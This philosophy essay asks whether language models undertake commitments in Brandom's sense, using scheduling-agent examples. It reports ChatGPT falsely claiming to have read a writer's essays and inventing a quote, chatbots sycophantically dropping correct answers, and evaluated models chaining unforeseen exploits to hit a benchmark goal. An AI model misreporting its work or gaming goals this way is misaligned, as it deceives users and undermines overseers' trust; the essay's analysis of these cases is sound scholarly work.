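A model that reproduces good inferences may still not be committed to their conclusions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains what a commitment would involve. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city or that France is a sovereign country. The paper proposes measuring whether models respect such obligations. This is a good test of whether a model's claims are consistent, but a carefully edited encyclopedia would also pass it, and we don't regard an encyclopedia as committed to what it says.

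*Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta 2026) sets out and extends that article's case against crediting models with commitments. The case rests on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving as the rule requires. Children learn to speak among people who treat them as answerable for what they say. Models learn which words tend to follow which, and on this view even later training with human feedback teaches them only more statistical regularities. The article therefore calls their outputs "simulations of assertion". It considers whether a chatbot might be asserting things on somebody else's behalf, but finds that usually no such person can be identified. It also rejects a comparison with a small child who can only partly make assertions, on the grounds that the child has begun to respond to norms of inference while the model responds to norms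 of another kind. Sambrotta suggests calling the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

This argument's step from how a model learned to what it learned is too quick. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, but it came to keep track of the board. The argument also requires more than Brandom's definition of undertaking a commitment does. The men who took the recruiting officer's shilling didn't understand that doing so committed them to serve, but others could properly treat them as committed. By the same standard, a model needn't grasp a norm *as* a norm before it can make a claim.

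But the recruits, unlike a drinks machine that accepted the shilling, could learn what they had done and then serve or desert. Marchettoni (2025) proposes a test that reflects this difference, under which an AI system can belong among those who give and ask for reasons if it can do so itself. Marchettoni adds that the great complexity of neural networks doesn't disqualify them.

A model can easily appear to commit itself, as a case described in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) shows. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. A person who promises something impossible is still committed, and owes at least an explanation when the goods don't arrive. Customers would have had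 to expect the same of Claudius to treat it as committed.

### Giving way under challenge

Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and had given it links. ChatGPT praised the essays without retrieving them. When she noted that it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram and asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted a remark about Instagram. She told it she had never written that. It eventually admitted it hadn't been able to open the essay, but said it could usually read her pieces on another site, although it hadn't read those either.

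A person who behaved like this would be a liar, and liars take part in giving and asking for reasons, though badly. So the conversation doesn't show that ChatGPT was outside the practice. A better question is what makes a model withdraw a claim. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. If Ben has seen the finance team's booking and Ana asks whether he is sure room 4B is taken, he should mention the booking. If he apologises and says the room is free, he is responding to her displeasure rather than to a reason.

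We could test whether a model responds to reasons by varying how the user challenges it. Suppose a model withdraws true claims in 60 of 100 conversations when the user merely expresses doubt, and in 65 of 100 when the user presents good evidence against them. The evidence makes hardly any difference. If the figures were 5 and 90, the model would be responding to reasons, whatever else we thought of it.

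In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) treated a model's opening position as a set of commitments. Muhammad then pressed the model to redescribe the position in morally loaded words and gave it an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly treat its withdrawals as its own. Muhammad concludes that the explanations models produce are tools for people who give reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants. But Muhammad had only stipulated the finding, and a person asked to suppose that a study came out badly needn't change her mind about anything.

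Stone and Stojnić trace the habit of giving way partly to training, because the people who rate answers often prefer ones that support their own mistakes. If this is the cause, the habit is a fault in how companies trained these chatbots and does not follow from being a language model. Guinzburg's chatbot is also several generations old. And in the experiments on implanted facts, many models stuck to what they had learned from invented documents even when researchers challenged it.

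*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theory of Jürgen Habermas, which holds that people who communicate can reflect on the norms they act on and change them. It argues that chatbots adapt to what users type without reflecting on norms or changing them. A model that gave up true claims only for good reasons would still fall short of Habermas's standard if it never questioned what it counted as a good reason.

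### Answering for it the next day

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that only something we can hold to account can be a language user. Holding it to account requires being able to correct it with rewards and sanctions, and Sambrotta says machines can't appreciate anything as a punishment.

Training with human feedback resembles a sanction. People compare answers to the same question, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. If it scores the preferred answer r₁ and the other r₂, training reduces the quantity

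−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points more than the other and about 2.13 when it scores two points less, so the network changes much more in the second case. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa see this process as one source of norms for the model. But a rater may simply like one answer better, even if it is a pleasant falsehood, without thinking that the other broke a commitment. The adjustment also affects only later conversations, so it does not correct a false claim that somebody may still be relying on.

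Brandom also counts the loss of a right as a sanction. If the scheduling agent has wrongly reported that 4B was free, the office can refuse to act on its reports until Ben has checked them. This takes away an entitlement, and the agent doesn't have to suffer for the sanction to work. The agent does have to respond suitably, for example by consulting the door sensor before its next report, and the office needs some way to restore the agent's standing. Sambrotta's objection is therefore convincing against punishing a machine, but not against holding it to account.

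Memory is a more practical obstacle. Shevlin observes that many beliefs a model acquires from a user last only for one context window (the text it can take in at once), or for one user's account if the system has a memory. If the agent promises Ana the room on Monday and she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, it may have no record of the promise. Notes would help, much as a firm's files help new staff honour old contracts. But someone who merely reads the note doesn't owe Ana the room, so the office would also have to treat the agent that reads it on Tuesday as the one that made the promise on Monday.

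For now, people answer for what machines say. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only if somebody accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong, because Ana can rely on the agent as she relies on a thermometer, by knowing that it is usually right. She needs a responsible person only if she wants to rely on somebody's word. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes an incident of July 2026 in which models that OpenAI was evaluating combined unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal. Fenoglio argues that the people who had set the goal and the permissions, and who answered for the breach, remained accountable. That is true, but it does not settle whether the models can be asked for reasons, because an employer also answers for its employees' mistakes and still asks them to explain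 their thinking.

### Keeping score on the user

Ana and Ben each keep track of claims they reject. According to Stone and Stojnić, Sharma and colleagues also found that chatbots often repeat their users' mistaken preconceptions. A model that adopts whatever its user says can't distinguish what the user believes from what is true. Brandom and Davidson thought speakers gained this distinction by interpreting one another.

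Guinzburg's conversation shows a subtler failure. Her question implied that the essay mentioned Madonna and Instagram, so ChatGPT was entitled to repeat this on her authority, but it presented the information as something it had read. It built on the claim without keeping track of where its entitlement came from. Stone and Stojnić note that its replies were otherwise coherent, answering her questions, drawing contrasts and giving causes. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe a related fault, wording a claim more strongly than the available evidence entitles one to. A reader may then use the overstated claim as a premise and pass the error on to people who never saw the original.

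An office could directly test whether its scheduling agent keeps score. Suppose Ben tells the agent that room 4B is free all week, then admits that he was guessing. The agent should stop offering it on Ben's authority. But if Ben doesn't withdraw the claim, and later tells a client that 4B is full, the agent should point out the contradiction. By doing both, it would treat him as committed to the claim but not entitled to it, as the villagers at the bridge treat a man who guessed.

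Leighton distinguishes two ways that models passing some of these tests might relate to norms. They are *responsive* to norms if they track claims, adjust to corrections and repair misunderstandings. They *own* norms only if they treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable. Leighton thinks language models already take part in linguistic practice in the first way but not the second. Whether this counts as speaking depends on one's theory of meaning, and Leighton recommends adding requirements only when they help to explain something.

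This advice is sensible for someone who wants to know how chatbots help people coordinate, but it doesn't suit the community claim, because Brandom explains content by commitments. If Leighton is right about what models can do, the models' contents are still derived on Brandom's theory.

### What the surveys measure

Many people say that chatbots may have minds. Shevlin reports that Colombatto and Fleming, in a study published in 2024, explained to participants what consciousness was and then asked how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero. In a 2025 Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". They seemed to respond more to behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question than to expressions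 of empathy. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical about machine consciousness, and southern Europeans more open to it.

Both results are weaker than they seem. The two-thirds would include anyone who put the probability at one per cent, and the third may include people who had the thought only once. Shevlin also distinguishes *unironic* attributions, which people mean literally, from *ironic* ones, like those we make to characters in a novel. Many users of companion chatbots may be in between, or not know which they mean. Companies design these products to make the ironic attitude hard to maintain.

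More importantly, these questions were about consciousness, which Brandom separates from being able to give reasons, so the answers don't tell us how many people treat chatbots as thinkers in his sense. A man may be certain that his companion chatbot loves him and never ask it to justify anything. An auditor who thinks her chatbot feels nothing comes much closer to recognising it as a thinker if she questions its every figure, remembers which ones it withdrew, and expects it to explain the change.

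She would recognise it fully only if she also let it hold *her* to account. If it objected that her own total conflicted with a figure she had accepted an hour earlier, she would have to treat the objection as needing an answer. People sometimes respond to a chatbot this way in the middle of an argument, but they can close the window at any time without having to explain why. An office that recognised its scheduling agent would have to give up some of that freedom. It would delay a booking until somebody had replied to the agent's objection, and it would record the agent's claims separately from those of the company that built the agent.

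### Could our treatment make it a thinker?

Brandom explains undertaking a commitment by what others may properly attribute, which might suggest that enough recognition would turn a model into a thinker. Fenoglio comes close to allowing this. For Fenoglio, having commitments means holding a position in a practice, as being a judge does, and nothing a model does can show that it holds this position, however capable it becomes. In exchanges between people and models, only people keep score of commitments. But Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this position.

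Treating something as a participant in giving and asking for reasons can't be enough to make it one. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, but that didn't make the pigs able to answer the charge. Brandom requires that an attribution be proper, not just that people make it. A natural standard is whether the creature can defend a claim, give one up for a reason and notice when others have gone back on theirs.

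If so, behaviour matters more than Fenoglio allows. The watcher on the hillside had only behaviour to go on when she decided that the villagers were making claims. Fenoglio could fairly reply that behaviour gives us grounds for conferring a position but doesn't confer it. Even so, behaviour would count in favour of conferring the position, just as good driving counts in favour of granting a licence. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* addresses the better question of when a model's behaviour and role in society make it reasonable for people to attribute mental states to it.

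Treating a creature as a thinker can also change what it is able to do, as it does with toddlers. If an office kept a record of its AI agent's claims and confronted the agent with it, the agent would have something to be consistent with. This would help make the agent a better reasoner. Dennett and Stalnaker could accept that causal effect without supposing that being recognised by others is part of what belief is.

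### Agents with no one watching

Fenoglio also considers systems that exchange messages only with one another. Ashery and colleagues found that conventions can emerge among interacting models, but Fenoglio denies that these are norms until people take them up at some stage. In Fenoglio's view, if no person ever reads or acts on the messages, the system is only processing signals, and its outputs mean nothing until somebody interprets them.

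This is stricter than Brandom's view that it would be hard but not impossible for a group of computers to give their own messages meaning, and it seems arbitrary. The villagers' warnings already had meaning before the watcher arrived. Fenoglio has to explain why a community of programs would need an outside reader when a community of people doesn't.

According to Fenoglio, this is because people design the protocols that such systems use to coordinate. Suppose two firms share a room, and their scheduling agents negotiate over it every night with a third agent that runs the building. One firm's agent claims the room for a client, but the door sensor shows that nobody came. The other agents stop relying on its claims for a week but still charge its firm for the room. If an engineer wrote the rule that an agent is not trusted for a week after making a false claim, the agents may only be enforcing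 the engineer's norm.

But suppose the building's agent objects that a week is too long when the client was ill, and the others accept this. They apply the more lenient rule, which no engineer wrote, to the next case and criticise an agent that forgets it. The agents would be doing more than settling into a convention, because they would have changed the rule for a reason and would treat departures from it as mistakes. The engineer's part in starting the practice wouldn't show that it still belonged to the engineer, because people also learn their first norms from somebody else.

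These agents' claims could be their own even though they would probably write in English, whose words already had meanings. English-speaking settlers on an empty island, for example, would be making their own claims about where to find water. A harder question is whether copies of one model can hold one another to account. They may all make the same mistake and find it convincing, so their challenges to one another might not expose it. Giving the agents different sources of information would help, since an agent that can read the door sensor can correct one that has only read the calendar.

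### From thinker to moral status

If we recognised such an agent as a thinker, we would be obliged to answer its objections, report what it said accurately, and not hold it to claims it had properly withdrawn. These obligations concern its standing as somebody who makes claims, and they don't settle whether we may switch it off.

Many philosophers would say that whether deleting a system would harm it depends on whether it can suffer or enjoy anything. Sambrotta discusses recent proposals, including one by Simonelli, that a system could understand concepts without being sentient. Such a system might be able to show us that our argument for deleting it was invalid and still have nothing to lose by being deleted. A cat can't assess arguments, but it can suffer and enjoy things, so it has something to lose by being killed.

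Recognising an agent as a thinker may imply that things can go better or worse for it. This follows if a thinker must have desires and if, as some theories hold, a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, whether or not one feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* takes this possibility seriously for language agents. However, the scheduling agent's desire to avoid a clash is a weak basis for a right to exist, especially if cancelling every meeting would satisfy it.

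Sambrotta (2023) describes persons as having both rights and obligations, and expects that complex AI systems could one day have both. If we hold an agent responsible for a false report, fairness requires us to hear its explanation and not to blame it for an error in the calendar. Accepting this wouldn't transfer its owner's debts to it, so a client it turned away from a double-booked room could still send the bill to the firm.

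The surveys give a reason to keep these matters apart. Shevlin suggests that designers should stop chatbots from claiming states they plausibly lack, such as emotions and bodily sensations, though it may be acceptable for them to speak of what they believe or want. A chatbot's saying "I think you're wrong about the room" prompts us to check the room, whereas "It hurts me when you doubt me" discourages us from asking for its reasons.
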